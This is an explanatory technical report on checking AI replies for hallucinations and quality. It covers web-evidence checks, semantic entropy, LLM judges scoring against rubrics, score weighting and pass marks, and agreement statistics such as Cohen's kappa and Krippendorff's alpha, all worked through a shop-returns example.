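Many products answer general questions without a supplied document, so a check can search the web for evidence instead. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, describes one score that splits a response into sentences, compares each with outside sources, and reports the share of sentences those sources support. The comparison is the same as with a supplied document, but the search adds errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* notes that web evidence can come from the wrong time, which matters for claims about current events.

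Missing evidence is harder to interpret in a web search than in a supplied document. If a shop's policy does not mention a free courier, the assistant should not promise one. But if a web search finds nothing about a claim, the claim may be false, or the search may have missed the right page. Searching for every claim is also slow, so web search suits later review better than a blocking check in a live chat.

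Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. The idea is that answers tend to stay the same when the model has learned the material well and vary when it is guessing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that applies this to each sentence of a response by testing whether other sampled responses contradict it.

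Semantic entropy measures disagreement between whole answers. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, explain it with the question "What is the capital of Canada?" An entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" count as one meaning. If *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*, the semantic entropy is

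SE = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ.

If four samples give Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the entropy is 1.5 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. Four samples that all give Ottawa have an entropy of 0.

Newer versions do the comparison with less compute. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) replaces the entailment model with embeddings and detects hallucinations about as well. Embedding similarity works better here than for comparing a response with a policy, because the method only has to identify answers that mean almost exactly the same thing.

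Results for sampling vary a lot between datasets. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.68 on TRIVIA+, close to the judge's 0.69. On RAGTruth's questions it caught 92% of the hallucinated answers, but only about a fifth of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. The extra samples also make every request slower and more expensive.

### Why a consistent mistake escapes

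If all four samples answer Toronto, the entropy is also 0. The method cannot distinguish them from four samples that answer Ottawa, because it compares the model's answers only with one another. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy reflects how likely the model is to give one answer rather than another, and that a wrong answer can be very likely.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats. They took wrong answers from four open models on trivia and science questions and drew 15 more samples for each. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, they counted the error as self-consistent. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and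 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. In several cases it scored below 0.5, meaning that it rated the repeated errors as less suspicious than correct answers more often than not.

Errors that a model repeats across samples are common enough to matter. Li and colleagues found that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of one small model's hallucinated answers. In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many that stayed consistent. The errors that remain in a better model may therefore be the ones that comparing samples is worst at finding, although the largest model Tan and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024.

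Once a model writes an invented claim in a long response, that claim becomes part of the text it continues from. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on invented claims that directly followed another invented claim than on the first in a run. About 10,900 of the invented claims directly followed another, and about 2,900 came first in a run.

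Checking a response with a second model can help more than drawing more samples from the first, because models often make different mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. Li and colleagues instead trained the original model to vary its wording. For one Llama model on trivia questions, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82, a modest gain available only to companies that can train the model they use.

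### Faithful answers that are still wrong

When a check compares each claim in a response with a source text, the model's repeated mistakes matter less because the source is outside the model. But the result is only as reliable as the source, so a reply that follows a store's outdated returns page will pass.

An automatic correction could introduce an error if the source is out of date. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the draft answer is 5%, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024", so the service changes the answer to 4.5%. If the bank had since raised its rate to 5%, the correction would replace a true answer with a false one. Microsoft tells its customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports the company's caution that the feature makes answers match the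 source documents more closely but does not guarantee accuracy.

The check misses omissions for a different reason. It takes its list of claims from the response, so a fact the response leaves out, such as the store credit, is never checked. A relevance score may not catch omissions either. AWS, for example, divides long text into chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is.

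A check for omissions has to start from the returns policy and identify which parts the reply should have included. Most of the policy is irrelevant to any one customer, so a program cannot require the reply to include all of it. Someone has to list what a complete answer to this kind of question contains, and a judge model can then score the reply against that list.

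## How a judge model scores a response against a rubric

The shop's rubric for the headphones question might have four criteria: the reply states whether the shop accepts opened headphones, mentions store credit, matches the returns policy and has a friendly tone. The judge receives this rubric, the customer's question, the policy and the draft. It returns either a verdict on each criterion or a single verdict on the draft. The product converts this to a number and compares it with the pass mark.

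### From the prompt to the verdict

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt template that is still in use. The template describes the task, defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and lists evaluation steps. It ends with the text to grade and a form with a blank for the score. People write the task description and the criterion, but the model drafts the steps. For coherence in a news summary, the steps included identifying the article's key points and checking whether the summary presented them in a logical order.

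The main test used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. Experts had rated each one from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The evaluation steps only slightly raised the average correlation between GPT-4's ranking of the summaries and the experts' ranking, from 0.500 to 0.514, where 1 would mean an identical order.

A live product needs a verdict that software can read. The manual for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models, describes one such check in *LLM-as-a-Judge*. The check sends the judge the conversation, the response and the criteria. The judge returns a weighted total and, for each criterion, a score from 0 to 100, its reasoning, and a pass or fail. If LiteLLM cannot read the verdict, it releases the response, so a formatting fault in the judge's output can let a bad response through.

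A judge model writes from beginning to end, so its reasoning can influence the score only if it comes first. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) therefore has its judge write a reason of up to 300 characters and then a probability that the answer is correct. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe the evidence that reasoning improves verdicts as mixed and recommend testing judges with and without it. Their software for rubric-based judging requires an explanation with every verdict, but they warn that these explanations can be rationalisations and do not replace human review.

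### From the verdict to a number

The simplest method is to use the number that the judge writes as the score. Liu and colleagues found that one number often dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that models usually write whole numbers even when asked for decimals. Many responses of different quality therefore get the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that scores for single responses also bunch near the top of the scale and change when the judge runs again.

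More information is available just before the judge writes the number. At that point the model has a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, including each permitted score. G-Eval multiplies each level *r* by its probability *P*(*r*) and adds up the results:

expected score = Σ *r* × *P*(*r*).

Suppose the shop's judge rates the completeness of two replies about the headphones. One mentions store credit but leaves out how to return the item, and the other includes both.

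| Level | Probability for the partial reply | Probability for the full reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Most probable level** | **4** | **4** |
| **Expected score** | **3.65** | **4.35** |

The partial reply's expected score is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.65. With a pass mark of 4, a product would release both replies if it used the most probable level, but only the full reply if it used the expected score.

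*TrustJudge* (2025) argues that taking the most probable level can give different distributions the same score, while the expected score keeps more of the information. The expected score still loses some, since a judge that put half its probability on 1 and half on 5 would have an expected score of 3, the same as a judge that was certain of 3. A product that kept the whole distribution could send the divided case to a person.

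In G-Eval's tests, expected scores raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on summaries, dialogue, translation and other tasks. In most of the valid comparisons, expected scores followed human ratings more closely than the most probable level did.

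The same idea works for a yes-or-no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens. If "Yes" and "yes" together have a probability of 0.60, "No" and "no" have 0.30, and other tokens have the remaining 0.10, the result is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. With only a written "yes", a reader couldn't tell a score of 0.67 from one of 0.99.

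Getting the probability of each possible score can be difficult. A judge's reasoning may contain other digits, as in "Step 2", so the software has to identify which one is the score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tests judges on tasks with images, looks for the label "Score:" and uses the last suitable digit if the label is missing. The paper reports that this method found the right digit in all 300 outputs checked by hand. The Gemini service it used returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the paper assigned any missing score a probability of 0.00001.

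Some services don't return probabilities. GPT-4 didn't return them in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues ran it 20 times on each summary and used the share of runs that gave each score as its probability. Repeating runs this way is too slow and expensive for most blocking checks. Written reasoning can also reduce the benefit of expected scores, because a judge may put nearly all its probability on 4 after writing reasoning that supports a 4.

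### Quality signals that the score misses

A judge model's internal activity can be a better guide to quality than the score it gives. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the 1,600 SummEval summaries on all four criteria. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it produced the score and broke that activity down into features, which are patterns that are either on or off for a given text.

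For each model and criterion, between 42 and 87 features were active disproportionately often on either good or bad summaries. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' ratings from those features, and tested it on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

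| Criterion | Gemma 3's score | Probe on Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5's score | Probe on Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, although the two gains on relevance are small enough to be noise. The comparison favours the probes because only they learned from expert ratings. To allow for this, Haldar and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings from the judges' output. This model did better than the judges' raw scores but not as well as the probes on internal features.

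The rubric may explain much of the fluency result. It included formatting problems among the faults to look for, and every SummEval summary is in lower case. If the judges penalised the lower case and the experts ignored it, a better rubric could remove much of the gap. The study also rounded each expected score to a whole number, which discards some of the information that expected scores are meant to preserve.

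To train a similar probe, a team would need a set of drafts with human ratings and would have to run an open model, because commercial services do not normally expose their models' internal activity. Haldar and colleagues recommend using probes to diagnose a judge, not to replace its score. If a probe agreed with people much better than the score did, that would be a reason to revise the prompt before looking for a stronger model.

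### General models, trained judges, reward models and decision models

Most of the judges described so far are general-purpose language models with a grading prompt. A team can change the rubric by editing the prompt, and the judge can output an explanation with its verdict. Such a judge is comparatively slow because it generates its answer token by token.

A trained judge has learned from graded examples, as MiniCheck did for groundedness. Developers trained Prometheus 2, an open model, to score text against explicit rubrics. A small trained model can be more accurate than a much larger general one on the task it has learned. Rao and Callison-Burch compared graders on students' answers to chemistry exam questions, using 27 yes-or-no criteria. RoBERTa, an older language model trained on graded answers, agreed with the human graders 86.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with them 78.0%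 of the time with only a prompt and 80.7% with five graded examples. But a shop would need graded replies to train such a model, and probably new ones whenever its criteria changed substantially.

A reward model returns a single number for a response. Developers use these models mainly to train other language models, and usually build them from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. In the standard method, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

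*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Training therefore does not determine what a score of 2 means on its own, so a company would have to set a pass mark using its own labelled responses.

Decision models, such as the claim checker Jev, return only probabilities. *Think Before You Act* (2026) credits TypeSafe AI with introducing them in 2026. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model can choose from a list of options, give a score on a set of levels, or answer yes or no. For the first two, it returns a probability for every option or level, so software doesn't have to search written reasoning for a digit.

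*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) prints the request sent to Kev-4B, an open model of the same type. The request contains the user's question and the response, followed by several questions about them. One is whether the response is correct and of high quality, and another is for a score from 1 to 6. Further yes-or-no questions cover whether every factual claim, calculation and reasoning step is correct and whether the final answer is right.

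Some decision models can handle only short inputs. Laya, the open model in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, accepts 1,024 tokens (about 750 English words), so a long returns policy would not fit alongside the question and the draft. Decision models also give no reason for a verdict, so a person reviewing a blocked reply sees only probabilities. Asking a separate question for each criterion partly makes up for this. Rao (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that two such models could often replace small general-purpose judges at much lower cost, though they tended to make the same mistakes.

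### Writing the criteria

A criterion can have a yes-or-no answer (binary), ordered levels (ordinal) or unordered categories (nominal). Whether a response mentions store credit is naturally a yes-or-no question, but friendliness comes in degrees, so ordered levels fit it better. Rao and Callison-Burch tried all three types on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On factual accuracy, a binary criterion, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four ordinal criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact reference level only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

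Those figures do not show that binary criteria are more reliable. The test had only one binary criterion, a yes-or-no guess is more likely to be right by chance, and the reference labels also came from a language model. An error of one level matters to a final check if it moves a draft across the pass mark. The only nominal criterion classified each response's length. The judge's overall accuracy on it was 81%, but the judge identified 70% of the responses labelled too brief and only 14% of those labelled too long.

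Each level of an ordinal scale needs a description, because a score such as "4 out of 6" is ambiguous without one. In the scale for Kev-4B, a response at level 4 is correct but has notable omissions or minor errors, while one at level 2 is "mostly wrong or misses the main point". The headphones draft belongs at level 2 or below. A reply that correctly offered store credit but did not explain how to return the headphones would fit level 4.

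A judge model can give the opposite of the correct verdict when a criterion is worded negatively. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a criterion from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations labelled by doctors. A response meets this criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. Their test response consisted entirely of unnecessary questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but then gave the verdict that it was met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict with no explanation. This was one invented case, but rubric writers can easily guard against the error by wording each criterion so that "met" describes what a good response does, such as "answers without requesting more information".

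A judge can read the whole rubric at once or answer one criterion per call. When it reads the whole rubric, its impression on one criterion can affect another, so a warm tone might raise the score for correctness. Rao and Callison-Burch's software uses a separate call for each criterion to reduce this risk. Han and Kim cite work by Huynh and colleagues on essays and instruction following, in which separate calls tended to improve judges' agreement with human graders. Added context and representative examples also improved agreement, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

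Breaking a rubric into a list may not help if the judge still scores every item in one call. When Han and Kim tried this on SummEval, agreement among their judges fell slightly, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.577 to 0.556.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more. With ten criteria and three judges, every draft requires 30 calls, although a product can run them at the same time. Each call can be cheap. Han and Kim paid about $237 for almost 130,000 short verdicts, less than a fifth of a cent each, but they used discounted batch processing, which is too slow for a live chat.

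### Weights and required criteria

Many checks combine the scores for individual criteria into a weighted average. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, a manual for a company's AI platform, lists default weights for judging a finished response. Harmlessness counts for 50, instruction following for 30 and relevance for 20. Suppose a judge gives a reply 100 for harmlessness, 100 for instruction following and 0 for relevance. The total is

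0.50 × 100 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80.

The reply does not address the question at all, but it would pass at LiteLLM's default pass mark of 80 and at Cloudera's defaults, which are between 70 and 75. When weights add up to 100, a zero on one criterion can block a response by itself only if that criterion's weight is greater than 100 minus the pass mark. At a pass mark of 70, the weight must be more than 30, so even a zero for instruction following would not block the reply.

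The headphones draft could score a perfect 100 under these weights because it is harmless and on topic, and none of the three default criteria covers correctness or support. It would lose marks for instruction following only if the shop had explicitly told its assistant to follow the returns policy.

LiteLLM's sample settings include correctness in a criterion called "helpfulness", which has a weight of 60. Tone has the other 40. A draft with full marks for tone would need only 67 out of 100 for helpfulness to reach a total of 80. The judge also returns a pass or fail for each criterion, but only the total can block the response.

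A better design is to make some criteria compulsory, so that the product releases a reply only if it meets all of them and its total reaches the pass mark. The shop could require replies to agree with the returns policy and leave tone in the weighted total. In LiteLLM, a team could probably do this by adding a second check with the policy as its only criterion, which would need another judge call. Each compulsory criterion can stop good replies by mistake, as each rule in code can, so there should be few of them.

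Penalties are a milder alternative. Rao and Callison-Burch allow criteria with negative weights, which reduce the score when the judge finds a specified fault. In a simple rubric of yes-or-no criteria, the software adds the weights of all the criteria the response meets, including negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive weights. It then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The shop might use this rubric:

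| Criterion | Weight | Headphones draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whether the shop accepts opened headphones | 3 | Yes |
| Mentions store credit | 4 | No |
| Has a friendly tone | 2 | Yes |
| Contains a promise that the policy rules out | −5 | Yes |

The draft scores (3 + 2 − 5) / 9 = 0. Without the penalty, it would score 5/9, or 0.56. A penalty needs a large enough weight to lower the score meaningfully. With a weight of −1, a reply that met all three positive criteria but offered a forbidden free courier would still score 8/9, or 0.89.

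The weights in this rubric are guesses, as they often are in practice. A team that has overall scores from human graders can estimate the weights from those scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for the chemistry exam by finding the weights that best reproduced the marks teaching assistants had given. Most of the weights were close to whole numbers.

How uncertain verdicts are handled can also change the score. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer "cannot assess" when a response lacks enough information, and their experiments normally skipped those criteria. Suppose the shop's rubric had no penalty and the judge returned "cannot assess" for store credit. Skipping that criterion would remove its weight from the calculation and raise the draft's score from 5/9 to 5/5. For a final check, it is safer to count an uncertain verdict on an important criterion as a failure or to escalate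 the draft.

### Which scale to use

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of a scale affects how well judge models agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All the scales allowed fractions, so a wider range did not offer more possible scores in principle. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not just their order, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

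| Scale | Agreement between the average human and average model score | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 was small, and the best scale depended on the task. For open-ended answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chatbot questions, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5. With only 25 items from each benchmark, differences of this size may be partly due to chance. The ranking of the scales stayed fairly stable when Li and colleagues changed how much randomness two of the models used.

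A single judge does worse than these averages suggest. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o reached 0.816, while the small model Mistral 7B reached only 0.596. So choosing a better judge can matter more than changing the scale.

*JudgeMoE* compared scoring ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 over 30 combinations of dataset and model, and each range was the best in at least one. Choosing the range using a separate set of labelled examples worked better on average than always using 1–5 or 1–10. A team with no labelled examples could reasonably start with 0–5. If it later moves to 0–100, multiplying its pass mark by 20 may not give an equivalent threshold, because models do not always rescale their scores consistently, especially for open-ended answers.

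### Repeated runs and different judges

The same judge can give the same response a different score on another run, because a language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open models, running each three times with identical prompts and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its article. The study measured each model's agreement with itself by Krippendorff's alpha, for which researchers often want at least 0.8, and its accuracy by balanced accuracy against human labels.

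| Judge | Agreement with itself | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the majority of three | Accuracy without random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off random sampling makes a judge consistent but less accurate. The loss was less than one percentage point for each model, no larger than the usual variation between runs. For a live check, that may be a reasonable trade for giving the same draft the same verdict, though the judge will also repeat its mistakes. Taking the majority verdict of three runs was more accurate in every case but requires three times as many calls. Prompts with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning made the judges neither more consistent nor more accurate.

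The models were less consistent when they chose the better of two conversations. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent, gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Several newer models are more stable. Han and Kim repeated part of their study three times and counted how often two runs gave different scores. On SummEval's five-level scale, scores differed in 8.6% of comparisons for Claude Opus 5.5 and 24.6% for GPT-6 Luna. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the figures were 3.3% and 8.6%. Verdicts may vary less when there are only two options, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5, set to minimise random choice, still gave different scores in 2.2% of comparisons on SummEval.

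Switching to a different judge model can change more verdicts than rerunning the same one. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports from three AI systems against 931 expert-written yes-or-no criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% for criteria about listing things or covering them in depth.

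Gemini and Sonnet ranked the three systems in the same order, but Gemini gave higher scores. OpenAI's system averaged 0.77 out of 1 with Gemini as the judge and 0.62 with Sonnet. If the pass mark were 0.7, one judge would often pass a report that the other would fail. A company that changes its judge therefore has to set the pass mark again, even if the new judge ranks responses in the same order.

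Combining several judges does not always help. On the chatbot conversations, combining three or five runs of Gemini 3 Flash raised its accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, and repeated runs made GPT-5.4-nano slightly less accurate. A panel of Gemini, GPT-5.4-nano and a small Llama model matched 57.1% of the labels, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone, which shows that two weak judges can outvote a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch tried each arrangement only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

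*JudgeMoE* learns how much weight to give each judge on each response. In its first ten tests, the average correlation with human scores was 0.383, up from 0.304 with equal weights. The best single judge in each test averaged 0.341, but the method's advantage over it was not statistically significant. With six more tests added, the advantage averaged 0.039 and was statistically significant.

### Clearer rubrics and agreement with people

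Disagreement among judges may mean that a criterion is ambiguous. If the shop's rubric includes "addresses the customer's situation", one judge might look for an answer about opened headphones, and another might accept sympathy. Han and Kim tested whether a team could find and fix such criteria without human ratings.

Han and Kim used five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and three datasets: SummEval, HealthBench and a set of Topical-Chat conversations in which people had rated qualities such as how natural and engaging the replies were. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and Topical-Chat rubrics into smaller sub-criteria, and HealthBench's 34 categories served as its sub-criteria, making 75 in total. The judges applied them to a sample of responses, and Han and Kim selected the sub-criteria that caused the most disagreement. Opus then rewrote those after seeing the disputed responses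 and the judges' reasons. Where possible, each new version included examples of a clear pass and a clear fail.

Han and Kim first tried to use ordinary code to check the sub-criteria. Opus could assign each one to any of four simple programs, which detected repeated phrases, unfinished endings, stray formatting and shared wording with the source. It assigned none of the 75, so Han and Kim could not test how well code would replace the judges. Other programs might still have been able to check some sub-criteria, because these four detected only surface faults and the rubrics were mostly about meaning.

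On SummEval, rewriting the disputed sub-criteria raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. As a control, Opus also rewrote an equal number of sub-criteria that Han and Kim had picked at random from the rest, and agreement stayed about the same, at 0.572. The improvement therefore depended on choosing the disputed sub-criteria to rewrite.

Agreement with the human experts did not improve. The rank correlation between the judges' average score and the experts' was 0.501 before the changes and 0.494 afterwards. This difference is too small to count as a decline, and the data are consistent with a small gain or loss. On HealthBench and Topical-Chat, the rewritten rubrics did not clearly improve agreement among the judges or with people. On all three datasets, rewriting the disputed sub-criteria led to slightly lower agreement with people than rewriting the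 random ones, though these differences could also be due to chance.

Han and Kim's explanation is that Opus had no way to know which reading of an ambiguous criterion the human raters had used. In the shop's case, it might have rewritten "addresses the customer's situation" as "acknowledges the customer's disappointment". All five judges could then agree that the headphones draft passes and still miss what the shop cares about. Three of the judges were Claude models, like the editor, so they may have been more likely to share its reading.

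Disagreement among judges can still reveal unclear criteria without any human ratings. Han and Kim recommend using it this way, then settling what the criteria mean with a small set of human labels or the original raters' instructions. The shop could have the people who handle returns label a few dozen disputed replies before anyone rewrites the rubric.

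## How agreement between judges and people is measured

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. This finding comes largely from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that six chatbots answered. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two answers or called a tie, and GPT-4 did the same. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person in 85% of comparisons, while two people agreed with each other in 81%.

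Both figures leave out ties, which removes more than a third of the votes comparing GPT-4 with people. With ties included, GPT-4 matched people in 66% of comparisons, and people matched one another in 63%. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but "85%" makes GPT-4 look wrong far less often than "66%" does. Without ties, agreement also rose from 70% when two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better.

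### Correcting for chance

All of these percentages are raw agreement, the share of items that both raters label the same way. Raw agreement can be high even when a judge is useless. Suppose the shop's staff pass 900 of 1,000 replies. A judge that passes everything agrees with the staff on 90% of replies but misses all 100 that the staff failed.

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own pass rate but chose which replies to pass at random:

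κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is raw agreement and *p*ₑ is agreement by chance, which is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed over the labels. For the judge that passes everything, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, the same as *p*ₒ, so kappa is 0.

A second judge passes 90% of replies, as the staff do, and agrees with them on 88%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

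κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

The judge and the staff disagree on 120 replies. Because each passes 900, half of these disagreements must be misses and half false alarms. The judge therefore misses 60 of the 100 bad replies.

The judge in this report's first worked example, with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, also agrees with people on 88% of replies.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
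|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Passes 90% of replies | 88% | 0.33 | 40% | 7% |
| Passes 84% of replies | 88% | 0.47 | 70% | 10% |

Raw agreement ranks the useless judge first and does not distinguish between the other two. Kappa ranks all three sensibly, but it gives the same weight to a missed bad reply and a false alarm. It also depends on how many replies are bad. If half of all replies were bad, the last judge in the table would have a raw agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.60. If only 2% were bad, its raw agreement would rise to almost 90% and its kappa would fall to 0.18, even with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate. A shop could therefore see kappa fall simply because its assistant had improved.

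### Several raters and numerical scores

Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, including cases where some raters have skipped some items. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For two raters and unordered labels, alpha is usually very close to kappa.

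The method of estimating chance agreement can greatly change the result. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at 26 MT-Bench comparisons of the same two chatbots in which the human raters were unanimous. The raters preferred the second chatbot in 92% of them, and Claude 3 Sonnet preferred it in all 26. Raw agreement was therefore 92%, but alpha, which estimates chance agreement from the labels actually given, was −0.02. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that every label is equally likely, was 0.85.

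Elangovan and colleagues recommend Randolph's kappa for measuring which chatbot people prefer overall, because the rare label matters little in that case. Alpha suits cases where the rare label is important. In a final check, bad replies are usually the rare label, so the shop should take an alpha near zero seriously. Elangovan and colleagues also warn that these statistics were designed for human raters, whose mistakes tend to vary. A judge often repeats its mistakes, and an agreement statistic does not reveal this pattern.

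For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how similarly they rank the items. Both ignore a constant difference, so a judge that adds two points to every human score still has a perfect correlation of 1. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 lower than people on a scale from 0 to 1. It has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

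The gap between the two kinds of measure was also large for G-Eval's relevance scores on SummEval, the news summaries described earlier. Elangovan and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, but an alpha of 0.25.

The simplest way to detect this problem is to compute the average offset, which is the judge's mean score minus the human mean. A positive offset indicates leniency. An offset near zero can still hide large errors, because scores that are too high for bad replies can cancel out scores that are too low for good ones. When Mistral Large 2 rated the coherence of the SummEval summaries, it never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. A plot of both sets of scores would show this difference even if the average offset were near zero.

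### Why 85% agreement can come with a kappa of 0.48

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 85.1% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.484.

Norman and colleagues explain this gap by chance agreement. With three fairly balanced labels (first answer, second answer or tie), they put chance at about one-third. But that correction is much too small to produce the gap:

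(0.851 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.78.

Ties explain the rest of the gap between the paper's raw agreement and its kappa. The raw agreement excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one-third, a kappa of 0.484 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 66% across all comparisons. Zheng and colleagues also found about 66% agreement for GPT-4 when they counted ties.

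Including ties therefore lowers Sonnet's agreement from 85% to about 66%, and correcting for chance then gives a kappa of 0.48. Ties account for about 19 points of the gap and chance for 17. The split changes slightly if the chance correction comes first. In the 2023 data without ties, GPT-4's 85% agreement and a chance level of 50% give a kappa of 0.70, and including ties lowers it to 0.49. In that order, chance accounts for 15 points and ties for 21. These figures are estimates because the true chance levels may differ somewhat from one-third with ties and one-half without.

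Results on RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, support this explanation. Each of its 2,981 items has one preferred response and one rejected response, with no ties. Chance agreement is therefore about 50%, at which the gap between raw agreement and kappa should equal the judge's error rate. The judges' error rate averaged about 9%, and the gap averaged about 10 points.

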